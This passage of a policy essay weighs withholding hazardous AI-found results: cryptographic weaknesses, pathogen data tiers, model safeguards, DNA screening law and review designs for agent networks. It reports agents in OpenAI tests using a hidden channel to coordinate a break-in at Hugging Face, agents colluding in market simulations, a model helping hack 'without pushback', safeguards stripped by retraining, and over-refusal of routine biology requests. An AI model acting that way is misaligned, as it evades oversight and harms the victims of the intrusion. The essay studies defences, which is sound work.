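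A better response is to do more of the maintainers' work for them. A finder could report the most serious flaws first and attach a tested patch to each report. Maintainers would still have to check the patches, since a bad one can break a program or create a new flaw, but checking a patch is usually quicker than writing one. AI companies are well placed to pay for this, because the models that find flaws can also draft patches.

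The cryptographic weaknesses went through only part of this procedure. OpenAI and Anthropic reported them privately and the government told people how to protect themselves, but no one has announced a deadline for publishing the details. No maintainer can repair the mathematics, so thousands of organisations have to replace the affected systems one by one.

### What made withholding possible

The two companies could keep the cryptographic findings private because very few people were able to make them. VandeHei named three companies, and only two have confirmed finding weaknesses. Having so few holders limits the unilateralist's curse. If each holder of a secret independently has a 10% chance of wrongly publishing it, the chance that at least one does is 19% with two holders and 88% with 20.

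The findings also came from unreleased models, so the companies controlled access to both the results and the models that produced them. They will lose some of this control when they release equally capable models, because a customer could then rediscover the same weakness without seeing the company's notes. Both companies said they were strengthening the safeguards on their commercial and internal models to stop the models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

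The developer of an AI model is therefore a control point, and in some ways a better one than a journal. It can see a finding months before anyone writes a paper, and it can limit what thousands of operators do with the model afterwards. But it knows most about its own researchers' work. A customer's agent might find something hazardous during a long, otherwise ordinary task, and the developer might not notice. The developer also cannot control other companies' models, or copies of a model that people have downloaded and run themselves.

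The companies could also call the NSA, which employs people who understand the mathematics and can handle secrets, and which could quickly warn the operators of sensitive systems. By contrast, the US policy on hazardous biology does not identify an office to receive voluntary reports. OpenAI and Anthropic also had a strong interest in seeing the cryptography replaced before anyone attacked it, because they rely on it like everyone else. None of these conditions holds on an open platform where agents post their own results and no such developer is in charge.

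### How much time secrecy buys

When two laboratories reach similar results within months of each other, the findings will probably not stay secret for long. How much that matters depends on how quickly defenders can act.

Suppose that defenders need *D* months to replace a weak system, and that attackers could use the weakness as soon as they learned of it. If the finder published at once, people would be exposed for all *D* months. If the finder kept quiet and an attacker obtained the weakness independently after *T* months, people would be exposed only from then until the defenders finished. Secrecy therefore saves *T* months of exposure, up to a maximum of *D*:

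exposure avoided = the smaller of *T* and *D*

If defenders need 48 months to replace the vulnerable system and someone else rediscovers the weakness after 12, secrecy avoids a quarter of the exposure. If rediscovery takes five years, secrecy avoids all of it. Secrecy has no further benefit once the defenders have finished the replacement.

This assumes that defenders work equally fast whether or not the details are published, but secrecy may slow them. A finance director, for example, may refuse to pay for an urgent replacement when nobody will explain what is wrong. If secrecy slows defenders by *s* months, the saving falls to the smaller of *T* − *s* and *D*. In the first example, a delay of six months would halve the saving, and a delay of more than 12 months would leave people worse off than immediate publication would. The vague warning of 2 December therefore risked slowing defenders,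 though the companies' endorsement and the alarm the warning caused may well have sped them up.

Nobody knows *T* in advance, so a simple approach is to assume that rediscovery is equally likely in every month. If the average wait is *M* months, the chance that the secret lasts until defenders finish is *e*^(−*D*/*M*), where *e* is about 2.718. The table applies this formula to three periods: the usual deadline for patching software, the time OpenAI and Anthropic have given themselves, and the time until Britain's deadline for its highest-priority systems.

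| Time defenders need | Average wait of 6 months | Average wait of 2 years | Average wait of 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (a software patch) | 61% | 88% | 98% |
| 7 months (the two companies' own systems) | 31% | 75% | 94% |
| 49 months (British priority systems) | Under 0.1% | 13% | 66% |

A software flaw will probably stay secret long enough if maintainers fix it on time. Secrecy probably won't last through a four-year replacement unless rediscovery is very slow, though it may still protect people for part of that time. Rediscovery also comes sooner when more groups are searching. If four groups were working independently and each would take two years on average, the first would succeed after six months on average.

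The two companies' experience suggests that rediscovery happens quickly, but it is only one case. They have similar models and hire from the same small group of experts, so a third laboratory could be much further behind. They did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses, and they are withholding the time between the two discoveries, which would be the best available evidence of how fast rediscovery happens.

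The announcement itself may have shortened the time until others find the same weaknesses. As with Fouchier's virus, the idea is now public and only the details are secret. Anyone with a strong model knows that there is something to find in the mathematics of systems now in use. Some outsiders had already guessed this. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had written that AI companies were almost certainly "sitting on one or more bombshells" and predicted that some would break deployed systems.

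A spy could also steal the findings instead of rediscovering them. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report from that week that both companies remained vulnerable to state hackers. This matters because governments are the attackers most likely to afford the computing power that a real attack would need. Secrecy may keep the findings from criminals, who probably couldn't use them anyway, more reliably than from states that could use them.

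Messages that an adversary has already recorded also can't be protected retroactively. Keeping a weakness secret only delays the day when someone can read them. A year's delay is valuable for a company's plans for next quarter but does little to protect a medical record or an informant's name.

### The case for openness

Cryptographers have unusually strong reasons to publish attacks. Nobody can prove that most systems in use are secure, so people trust a system because many capable researchers have tried to break it and failed. If researchers kept successful attacks secret, the absence of known attacks would be much weaker evidence that a system is secure.

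In its search for post-quantum standards, NIST invited cryptographers to submit designs and then let everyone attack them in public. In July 2022 it kept a design called SIKE for further study. Within a month, two researchers in Belgium had published an attack that broke a version of it in about an hour on an ordinary processor. SIKE had survived years of scrutiny by then, but organisations did not yet depend on it.

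Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, applied this argument to AI. Shafi Goldwasser won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for her work on the foundations of cryptography. She welcomed the lattice papers and wrote that confidence should come from a system's ability to withstand scrutiny. She supported careful disclosure of discoveries that threaten systems in use, because defenders need time, but opposed slowing research, because adversaries may make the same discoveries regardless. She disclosed that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. The company's field mostly relies on lattices, so she has a commercial interest in people trusting them, though CIRG reached a similar view of the attack.

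Goldwasser's distinction supports Anthropic's decisions to publish the lattice papers and to withhold the other weaknesses. It is harder to reconcile with the new safeguards on the companies' models, although OpenAI and Anthropic cited her in their joint statement. A model that refuses to help attack widely used cryptography will also refuse to help an academic test it. If the safeguards are strict, much of the research will move inside a few companies and agencies, which is close to what she warned against. The companies could limit this shift by giving vetted cryptographers fuller access, as OpenAI does for some biologists.

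CIRG also urged AI companies to report what they had tried, which systems had resisted attack, and how much effort they had spent on each. Such a report could help an attacker, as could the failed methods that agents post on open platforms. But failed attacks are also the main evidence that a cryptographic system is safe, and organisations choosing a replacement badly need that evidence. A company could publish a summary of its results without describing its methods.

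### Who decides

Soghoian, a privacy and security specialist, objected to the way the decisions were made. The government had told people that some of their encryption was weak without telling them which, and the experts who could explain were staying silent. He wanted officials to brief cryptographers and let them talk. He also thought the government should speak through NIST, which sets civilian standards, instead of the NSA.

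His concern about the NSA is reasonable, because the agency can use the same weaknesses to read other countries' messages. US agencies use a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, to decide whether to reveal a flaw they know about or keep it for spying. Soghoian thinks it is tilted towards secrecy. In this case the NSA urged people to replace the weak systems, which it would not do if its main aim were to keep them in use. But it could still benefit from keeping the details private, since foreign governments may replace the systems more slowly and previously recorded messages remain readable.

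VandeHei was more favourable, and called the cooperation "smart, proactive thinking". He argued that the NSA is the only federal agency with the expertise and staff for the job. That is a good argument for involving the agency, but it does not justify letting the agency and the companies alone decide when the public learns more.

The NSABB had its faults, but in the H5N1 case it published its reasons, and the public learned that some members had dissented. Nobody outside the 2026 discussions knows whether anyone disagreed, what options the participants considered, or what would lead them to publish. The companies also had their own reasons to please the government, which, if the Axios report is right, can obstruct the release of their models.

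Officials could fix much of this without revealing anything dangerous. They could let a few independent cryptographers with security clearances examine the findings, as CIRG did with the lattice papers, and publish the panel's view of whether the secrecy is justified. They could also set a date for reviewing the secrecy, since the case for it weakens every month as defenders make progress and rediscovery becomes more likely.

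### Patches and pathogens

Copying coordinated disclosure directly into biology would be a mistake. A 90-day deadline works for software because it pressures someone who can remove the danger. Maintainers can test a patch in days and send it to millions of devices at almost no cost, after which the details of the flaw are mostly harmless.

If a scientist finds a way to make a virus more dangerous, there is no maintainer to notify and no quick patch. A vaccine may take years to develop, may not work well, and will not reach everyone. Publishing after the 90 days would therefore release the hazard while people were still vulnerable. In the earlier calculation, *D* may be very long or infinite, so each extra month before rediscovery is valuable, and some details may deserve to stay secret indefinitely.

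Some biological findings are more like software flaws, because an identifiable group can test or strengthen a defence. DNA synthesis companies could update their software before Microsoft's study appeared, and the CDC could test an antitoxin against the new botulinum toxin. In such cases, it makes sense to withhold the details until the group has finished that work.

Weaknesses in deployed cryptography are harder to defend against than software bugs but easier than dangerous pathogens. Replacement cryptography already exists, but installing it everywhere will take years, and it cannot protect encrypted data that adversaries have already copied.

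## Controls on data, models and DNA synthesis

OpenAI and Anthropic could keep their cryptographic findings secret because very few people had them. Once an agent posts a finding on an open platform, nobody can reliably take it back, but others can still make it harder to use. Scientists can restrict the data that AI models need to learn about dangerous viruses, AI companies can limit what their models will do, and DNA manufacturers can refuse to make a hazardous sequence. In November 2026 the US government made verified DNA screening compulsory for the first time, though only for buyers with federal research money. Good screening would make it less important to hold back biological findings, but it wouldn't help with weaknesses in software or cryptography, which an attacker can exploit without a laboratory.

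### Five levels of pathogen data

AI models for biology learn from large collections of genetic sequences, protein structures and laboratory measurements. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) proposed restricting the data most likely to help a model design a worse pathogen. They sorted it into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), with stricter controls at each higher level.

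| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Who could use the data |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | Anyone |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Approved users, with access logs and limits on bulk downloads |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, persist in the environment or escape detection | Users with accredited identities and hardware keys |
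| BDL-3 | How viruses that infect people spread, cause disease and resist immunity or treatment | Users with approval for a specific purpose, inside a secure computing system |
| BDL-4 | How altered versions of potential pandemic viruses become more dangerous than natural ones | Users who pass screening in advance, inside a secure system with further identity checks |

At the top two levels, scientists could run programs on the data but could not take it away. Health researchers already study patient records this way, for example through OpenSAFELY in England. A scientist who trained a model on the most hazardous data would have to leave the model inside the system too.

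Support for the tiers is less broad than some news coverage suggested. More than 100 researchers endorsed data controls in general at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on the safety of genetic engineering, but Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that they had endorsed the framework itself. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), a paper in *Science*, builds on the researchers' appeal and proposes restricting a narrow set of pathogen data while keeping almost everything else open.

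Nobody has put these controls in place yet. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. Scientists would classify their data before collecting it, and a committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline. Scientists could appeal the committee's decision. The rules would apply to everyone, including hobbyists and others without federal grants. They would not apply to data on a pathogen causing a major outbreak, because health officials need it quickly.

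The proposal covers only newly created data, because data already on the internet can no longer be controlled. It may still be worthwhile, since Yassif expects that scientists have yet to generate most of the data that future biological models will need. Biological data is also expensive and takes expertise to produce, whereas computing power and code are easy to get.

A weakness of the plan is its assumption that a model needs laboratory measurements of how viruses behave before it can predict dangerous changes. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledged that some models already predict how well a virus will do from genetic sequences alone. If later models can learn enough from public sequences, restricting new measurements will achieve much less.

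*The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (National Academies, 2025) warned that restricting large amounts of data was impractical and would probably hinder research. Leaving BDL-0 open answers most of that objection, but BDL-1 is still fairly broad. It could cover new sequences from almost any animal or plant virus, and it includes computer-predicted protein structures, which agents could produce faster than any committee could classify them. Starting with only the top two levels would avoid much of this problem.

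### Refusals and monitoring by AI companies

Many agents run on a commercial AI model that stays on its provider's computers. The provider can train the model to refuse hazardous requests, use a second model to block dangerous answers, watch for repeated worrying questions from the same account, and suspend accounts. These controls can apply even to an operator who has no grant, employer or journal, and can take effect before the agent posts anything.

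It is hard to tell how well these controls work. CTC Sentinel (2026), a terrorism journal published at the US military academy at West Point, distinguished between a model having dangerous knowledge and giving it to a terrorist. It expected all leading models to have such knowledge eventually, and found no apparent plans to measure systematically how the models respond to people who ask for help with an attack.

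*BioTIER* (2026) partly fills that gap for biology with a set of test questions in three tiers of risk and a public tracker of how leading models respond over time. Some of the questions are harmless ones about risky topics, because a model that refused every question about viruses would look very safe but be useless to a vaccine developer. *BioTIER* says that good safeguards are hard to build because "hazardous" information has no clear definition, a difficulty that editors also had in 2003.

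Research agents are harder to monitor than someone asking a chatbot a question, because a hazard may emerge only from hundreds of ordinary requests. Agents in a network may also run on different companies' models, so that no provider sees all the work. But a provider can see much more of one agent's work than a platform host, which sees only what the agent posts.

### Removing hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

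A company can also try to keep a model from learning a dangerous skill. The Chinese company Moonshot measured how well this works before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model that anyone can download.

Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that as Moonshot trained the model further, it got steadily better at exploiting software flaws, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in a later stage, where the model practised tasks and received rewards for success. The company removed both and kept the general coding tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in widely used software, with three attempts at each.

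The released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the removal and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3 (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but undid only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. The loss was probably limited because exploiting a flaw takes many of the same skills as finding and fixing one, and Moonshot wanted to keep those skills.

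Moonshot defended the release by arguing that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, so it did not extend what attackers could do. It added that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. A rival open model from DeepSeek had also scored 85.7% on Moonshot's test, which suggests that K3.1 Pro added little to the hacking ability already available for download.

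The comparison with closed models is less convincing because it covers only ability. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of biological AI, rates risk by combining what a model can do with how easily people can get it and how bad the consequences could be. By that measure, a model that solves 81% of the tasks and can run on anyone's computer could be more dangerous than one that solves 90% under its provider's supervision.

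### Removing virus data from Evo 2

Removing data seems to have worked better in biology. The model Evo 2 learned from the genomes of a huge range of organisms, but its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The model did poorly at predicting how genetic changes affect viruses that infect people. ESM3, a model of proteins, also got noticeably worse at virus tasks when its developers excluded viral proteins.

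The tests are too different from Moonshot's to compare directly, but a plausible reason for the contrast is that most of what a model knows about a family of viruses has to come from data about viruses, whereas it can learn much of hacking from ordinary programming. The drawback is that scientists working on vaccines also get a weaker tool.

The removal was also partly reversible. Some of Bloomfield's co-authors trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect people. It became better at predicting sequences from such viruses that it had not seen, and at a task involving the virus that causes COVID-19. Anyone with the model, suitable data and enough skill could try something similar. Bloomfield and colleagues argued that controls on data would help, because an open model is less worrying if the data needed to restore its missing abilities is hard to get. The controls would not cover sequences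 that are already public.

### Why downloadable weights weaken monitoring

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training, and they contain nearly everything it has learned. When the developer keeps them on its own computers, every request has to pass through its systems. If someone downloads the weights and runs the model elsewhere, the developer can't see the requests, suspend the user, repair a faulty safeguard or recall the copies. The user can also retrain the model to stop refusing requests.

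A company that releases a model's weights can therefore rely only on what it did before the release, and some companies do little. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes tests that British and American government institutes ran in July. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, K3 was well behind the leading US models at offensive hacking, but its safeguards did not block such work and it helped "without pushback". Three months later, its successor solved more than twice as many tasks as K3 on Moonshot's test.

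The size of these models provides some protection. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. Even at half a byte each, they would fill about 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Most hobbyists would have to rent computers from a company, which could in principle do some monitoring. But an operator can choose among many such companies, and smaller models keep improving.

### How companies screen DNA orders

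To make a microbe from a posted design, a laboratory would usually order the DNA from a synthesis company or make it in-house with a benchtop synthesizer.

A company that screens its orders checks who the customer is and compares each order with known "sequences of concern", which are stretches of genetic material linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. When an order matches, the company has to find out whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. A vaccine laboratory, for example, may need part of a dangerous virus. The company can then fill the order, refuse it or report it. The US health department's guidance, on ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* page, also recommends verifying everyone who receives a sequence of concern and keeping records of each transfer.

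In 2002, scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, which showed why screening DNA synthesis orders matters. Companies had software for voluntary screening by the mid-2000s (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*). They learned that the software needs regular updates when it missed many of the toxins that Microsoft's researchers had redesigned.

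### The November 2026 screening policy

On 5 November the White House issued a national policy on screening synthetic DNA and RNA, under the same executive order that produced the July policy on dangerous research. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers only from certified suppliers. The government is phasing in the policy, which takes full effect in October 2027.

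To qualify, a supplier must verify its customers, use a NIST-verified system to screen every order above a short minimum length, report the orders it flags and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will maintain the list of sequences of concern and test suppliers by posing as an adversary. New benchtop machines must block any job that a verified system has not authorised.

A researcher can lose up to five years of federal funding for a violation, as under the July policy. The violation can also count against the whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to check what their laboratories buy.

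Drew Endy of Stanford University called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of *Science*'s reporting. He also worried that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the funding. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought the policy would make DNA harder to misuse, but said some of the key wording was still vague.

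The policy leaves out privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. The hobbyist in Ohio could legally buy DNA from a supplier that screens nothing. A supplier that sells both to customers the policy covers and to private ones may find it simpler to screen everyone, but one that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy applies only in the United States and does not cover machines already in use. She added that synthesis is not the only way to alter DNA.

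There is no public measure of how much of the market screens properly, but specialists' targets give some idea. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) gives the 2030 targets of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organisation, which wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers and 90% to recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests. The industry is presumably some way short of both. Sentinel Bio also wants policies and public reports to avoid revealing which suppliers might let a dangerous order through, because that would be an information hazard.

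### The Cotton–Klobuchar bill

Only Congress can extend the requirement to every supplier in the American market. On 29 January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which would direct the Secretary of Commerce to write binding rules. Every company selling synthetic DNA to American customers would have to screen orders, whoever paid for them, according to *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece supporting the bill. The bill also provides for audits and adversarial tests.

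The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and has not become law. A House bill on the same subject, introduced on 31 August, went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Both will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. NTI wants the sponsors to merge the bills and aim for a law early in the next Congress.

The delay has come despite support for a mandate from the main companies. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening. *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), by FAI, a think tank that helped to organise the letter, reports that Nobel laureates and leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed it too. Manufacturers that screen have a commercial reason to want a law, because they compete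 with others that save money by not screening.

A law would also have some influence abroad. Hopkins (2026) argued in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that, even without a treaty, foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep their access to American buyers. A foreign supplier with no American customers would not have this incentive. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own measures.

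### Whether screening makes withholding unnecessary

If DNA companies can stop people from making a dangerous microbe, there is less reason to stop anyone from publishing a design for one. Unlike reviewing papers and posts, screening DNA orders works no matter who wrote the design or how many agents have copied it. Companies examine only the orders, so they don't have to judge whether each of 100,000 daily posts might help an attacker. Scientists remain free to share nearly everything. Publishing a newly discovered hazardous sequence can even help, because NIST can then add it to its list.

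Suppose that publishing a finding would lead to 100 attempts to misuse it, that withholding it would prevent half of them, and that screening would stop 80% of any attempts made. Withholding the finding would then cut the number of attempts that get through from 100 to 50 without screening, or from 20 to 10 with it. Screening would therefore reduce the benefit of withholding from 50 attempts prevented to 10, a fall of 80%, which matches the share of attempts that screening stops.

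That would make publishing the better choice for most biological findings. It may not for the most dangerous ones, because even 10 attempts to start a pandemic would be too many. The calculation also assumes that the two controls work independently. Someone skilled enough to reconstruct a withheld finding may also be better at obtaining materials, so together the controls would stop fewer attempts than calculated. The 80% figure is also optimistic while the law covers only buyers with federal money, and a government with its own laboratories wouldn't have to order DNA from a supplier.

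Screening also recognises sequences, not ideas. A post about failed attempts could help an attacker without containing anything for a DNA company to check.

None of this helps with software or cryptography. In the calculation, the share of attempts that screening stops is zero, so withholding a finding keeps its full value. Someone who reads about an unpatched flaw may need only a laptop to exploit it, and no supplier has to approve an order. The closest equivalent to a supplier is an AI company whose model refuses to help, but a refusal does little to stop an attacker who can download a model that solves 81% of Moonshot's tasks.

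## How an agent network could screen its own findings

Some findings would be too dangerous to post even with good DNA screening. On an open platform, the agents and their hosts would have to catch them. Most published rules for agent networks deal with quality, credit and record-keeping. The few proposals about danger focus on the laboratory, which a hazardous post may never reach. Training agents to withhold and report hazardous results is the earliest possible check, and it still applies when an agent moves to another site. But current models can't reliably identify dangerous findings, so a network would also need to hold some posts for review.

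### Rules for populations of agents

Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026) open *A Society of Researchers* with an incident from July 2026, when about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests found a hidden way to exchange messages and used it to coordinate a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within days the agents had divided up the work and invented mailboxes, recruiters and vetoes. Asaria and colleagues conclude that a large population of agents will organise itself whether or not people plan for it, so people should design the organisation.

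One design for an agent network copies the institutions of science. Some agents act as principal investigators and propose projects. Three AI judges score each proposal for its method, value and boldness, and the best proposals win computing time. "Skeptic" agents can win funding to repeat or refute earlier results. A human "mayor" writes the calls for proposals, invites laboratories, instructs the judges and controls the supply of computing, but assigns no tasks. In a running version with about ten thousand agents, laboratories submitted around 150 proposals, and no human intervened between the opening of each call and the first project reports.

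None of the three judges checks whether a result could be dangerous. Adding a fourth to do this would be easy, and it would see each plan before anyone used computing time on it. This is an inference and not part of the proposal. Like grant review, this check would miss dangers nobody foresaw.

*Clarus* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records who did what, what evidence supports it and who deserves credit. An agent needs a limited permit to use a resource such as a laboratory robot, and the robot's owner sets the safety rules. Auditors look for missing evidence, false claims and abnormal patterns of collaboration, and can call in a human.

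The Science Context Protocol, described in *SCP* (Jiang, Lou and colleagues, 2025), gives more power to a central hub. The hub checks logins and permissions for each experiment, estimates the cost and risk of possible plans, keeps a permanent record and can pause or end a run. A hub like this could stop a hazardous project, but it appears to estimate the risk of running the experiment, not the risk of someone misusing the result.

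ClawdLab's software stops an agent from working outside its assigned role. According to Weidener and colleagues, people can comment but cannot vote or override the agents' decisions. That protects the agents' independence, but it also means a worried observer could not stop a project. Each agent receives a role card that lists forbidden actions and situations it must escalate, and a rule about hazards would fit well there.

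### Proposals about dangerous research

An early proposal, *Risks of AI Scientists* (2024), prioritized safeguards over autonomy. It suggested that a second model check an agent's output for harmful recommendations, and that developers limit agents' access to dangerous tools.

In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) propose that an independent AI overseer check the genetic sequences that agents order from automated laboratories. They work at Google DeepMind but present the paper as their personal views. The overseer would predict what each sequence would do, as well as compare it with known threats. If the predicted danger were too high, the order would stop and people would review it. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that someone might deceive the overseer or use unregulated equipment. For sensitive subjects, they would let outsiders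 reach AI scientists only through a monitored service that checked identities and could trace misuse to the people and institutions responsible.

*AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) suggests a simpler baseline, in which a person must explicitly authorise any physical experiment or irreversible intervention that an AI initiates. The paper recommends this rule to automated laboratories and review boards, but it could reasonably extend to agents' posts, because publishing a hazardous finding is also irreversible.

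*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) has the longest list of safeguards, including verified users, dual-use review, incident reporting, limits on what agents can buy, and "proportionate controls on releasing exceptionally dangerous procedural information". The last of these is the most relevant to a forum post. Putting it into practice requires deciding who applies the controls and how quickly.

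### One invented finding

Suppose that an agent, working entirely by computation, finds a change that makes a pathogen harder to treat. It might spread like this:

1. At 10:00 the agent writes the result in its private notes on the operator's computer.
2. At 10:20 it posts the result on a forum. Other agents check for new material every 90 seconds, so some have copies by 10:22.
3. At 11:00 another operator's agent repeats the calculation, corrects an error and posts a better version.
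4. The next morning the first agent submits a paper to an archive, where anyone can download the source files.
5. Within a week there are copies in other agents' memories, on a mirror site and perhaps in a collection of text for training new models.

At 10:00 the operator can keep the finding secret by deleting a file. By 11:00 two operators who may never have met have versions of it, and after a week nobody can list everyone who has it. A check therefore has about 20 minutes to prevent the release, and a later check can only limit the damage.

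Nobody appears to have tried any of the four designs below on an open agent network. The costs, timings and weak points given for them are therefore inferred from the published proposals and from cases such as the H5N1 papers.

### Holding posts before they appear

In the first design, AI models sort every new post. Most posts appear within minutes, but flagged posts wait for a decision from the host's human reviewers, who could send hard cases to a committee.

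*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes a suitable committee, though for a different field. Its members are the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert. Before they restrict anything, they must write down who could misuse the material, by what means, how much harm is likely, whether redaction or restricted access would help, how much to disclose, and when to reconsider. Omitting any of these is a reason not to approve the restriction. For the invented finding, the committee might announce that a treatment could fail but withhold the change that would make it fail.

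The main cost is staff. Even with two automatic checks, a platform with 100,000 daily posts would need about 27 hours of human review a day. One as small as Beach.Science might need only a part-time reviewer. The automatic checks must finish before the 10:20 post becomes visible. The reviewers can then take a day or two, because no other agent can see the post in the meantime.

The hold has to cover everything other agents can read, including comments, task logs and uploaded files. In Asaria and colleagues' society of agents, one agent listed the jobs running on the shared computers, mistook another laboratory's experiment for its own earlier work and cited the results. A hold that covered only forum posts would not have kept those results from the agent.

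A host could switch the hold off out of carelessness or on principle. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) defends a decision to release all of a group of agents' output before reviewing it, because the review would have taken months. The researchers wanted others to be able to build on the results immediately and to judge the review process. This is a good argument when the main risk is that results are wrong, but it does not address results that are correct and dangerous.

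The hold also fails if the agent moves. It could post the refused finding on a less careful site a minute later.

### Publishing a summary and sealing the record

In the second design, software writes and publishes a short summary of every result in a sensitive subject and encrypts the calculations, data and logs, so nobody has to recognise a hazard first. A custodian such as IBBIS then decides who may open the encrypted record. A public log, like the one that *Epistemic Norms* recommends, would show what kind of material was withheld, who signed the decision and when they would review it.

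Sealing findings mostly hurts honest readers. EinsteinArena's agents set records because they could download each other's full solutions, and sealing everything would end that kind of progress. The host should therefore seal only a few subjects, such as how dangerous pathogens respond to treatment. It must seal those records as soon as they are posted, because other agents may copy them before a later seal takes effect.

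The summary is hard to write because the details that make it useful can also help other agents reproduce the finding. Mentioning only a computational study of drug resistance is of little use to anyone, but revealing that a particular pathogen has become harder to treat shows other agents what to look for. Station's agents recovered most findings from the research questions alone.

A host that protects its encryption keys badly could lose every sealed record at once. The seal also covers only the host's copy. The 10:00 note is still on the operator's computer, and the agent can post it in full elsewhere.

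### Admitting only verified operators

In the third design, anyone can use the harmless parts of a platform, but only agents with verified operators can read or post on sensitive subjects. The host or an outside identity service decides whom to admit. NTI recommends looser checks for people who use a biological AI tool through a monitored service than for people who download it, because the provider of a monitored service keeps control of the tool. A platform could similarly admit more people if it let them read sensitive posts but not download them in bulk.

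Most of the work of verifying owners comes at the start. Checking the roughly 17,000 people who owned agents on Moltbook would take 8,500 hours at half an hour each, or about a year's work for five people. The checks might also shut out hobbyists.

In this design, the host must verify the operator before the agent joins. That would not stop the 10:20 post, because an honest, verified operator can still miss a hazard. But only known people receive copies, so the host can ask each of them to delete the finding. Tomašev and colleagues want automatic notices to go to everyone who has built on a result that later fails replication, and the same system could send these deletion requests. Recipients would also learn from such a request that the finding is important, so it would be safest to send it to people who had already signed an agreement.

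A careless host might approve everyone or ignore stolen accounts, and agents could move to a site that doesn't require names. Tomašev and colleagues suggest basing controls on computing power, because research agents need a lot of it and it is harder to copy than data. Such controls would apply wherever an agent posts, but they will weaken as small models improve.

### Training agents to withhold and report

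The fourth design can act at 10:00. The agent recognises the danger, keeps the result in its notes and sends a short report to a named body. The agent makes the first decision, so in practice that decision depends on how a company trained the model. The named body then decides whether to clear the finding, redact it or keep it private. Operators would pay almost nothing, but the body would need enough staff to handle many mistaken reports.

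*Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for agents that report wrongdoing. An agent may use only authorised channels, normally starting with a company's compliance office. Cases that are urgent, or that the company fails to act on, go to an independent auditor or a regulator. Screeners check that the claim fits the evidence and replace the agent's identity with a pseudonym. These rules cover reports about the organisation that makes or deploys the agent. The paper treats reports about the agent's user separately, as exceptions to a duty of confidentiality.

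Nobody has done anything wrong in the invented case, so the report would be more like a report of a software flaw. Operators could agree to such reports when they register. The first report should give only the subject and likely severity, because Slavkovik and colleagues warn that attackers could use a reporting channel to extract secrets. The named body could then ask for details through a secure channel.

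If several agents independently reported the same finding, the body would also learn how quickly agents rediscover findings and how long this one was likely to stay secret.

Evidence so far suggests that agents would often misjudge how dangerous a finding is. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested 16 combinations of AI models and the software that runs them as agents. Leading models missed many disguised threats, and a significant share of routine biology requests were refused. A survey, *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), warns that a safety check on a chatbot does not carry over to the same model when it works as an agent with tools.

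Asaria and colleagues also cite an experiment with AI agents in simulated markets. Enforced rules cut severe collusion from 50% to 5.6% of runs, while written instructions not to collude made no reliable difference. Collusion is a different problem from sharing hazardous findings, and training agents may work better than instructing them, but the result is a reason not to rely on the agents alone.

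This design is the least affected by a careless host or a move to another site, because the agent keeps its training wherever it posts. It fails if the operator chooses a model without that training or removes the training from a downloaded model.

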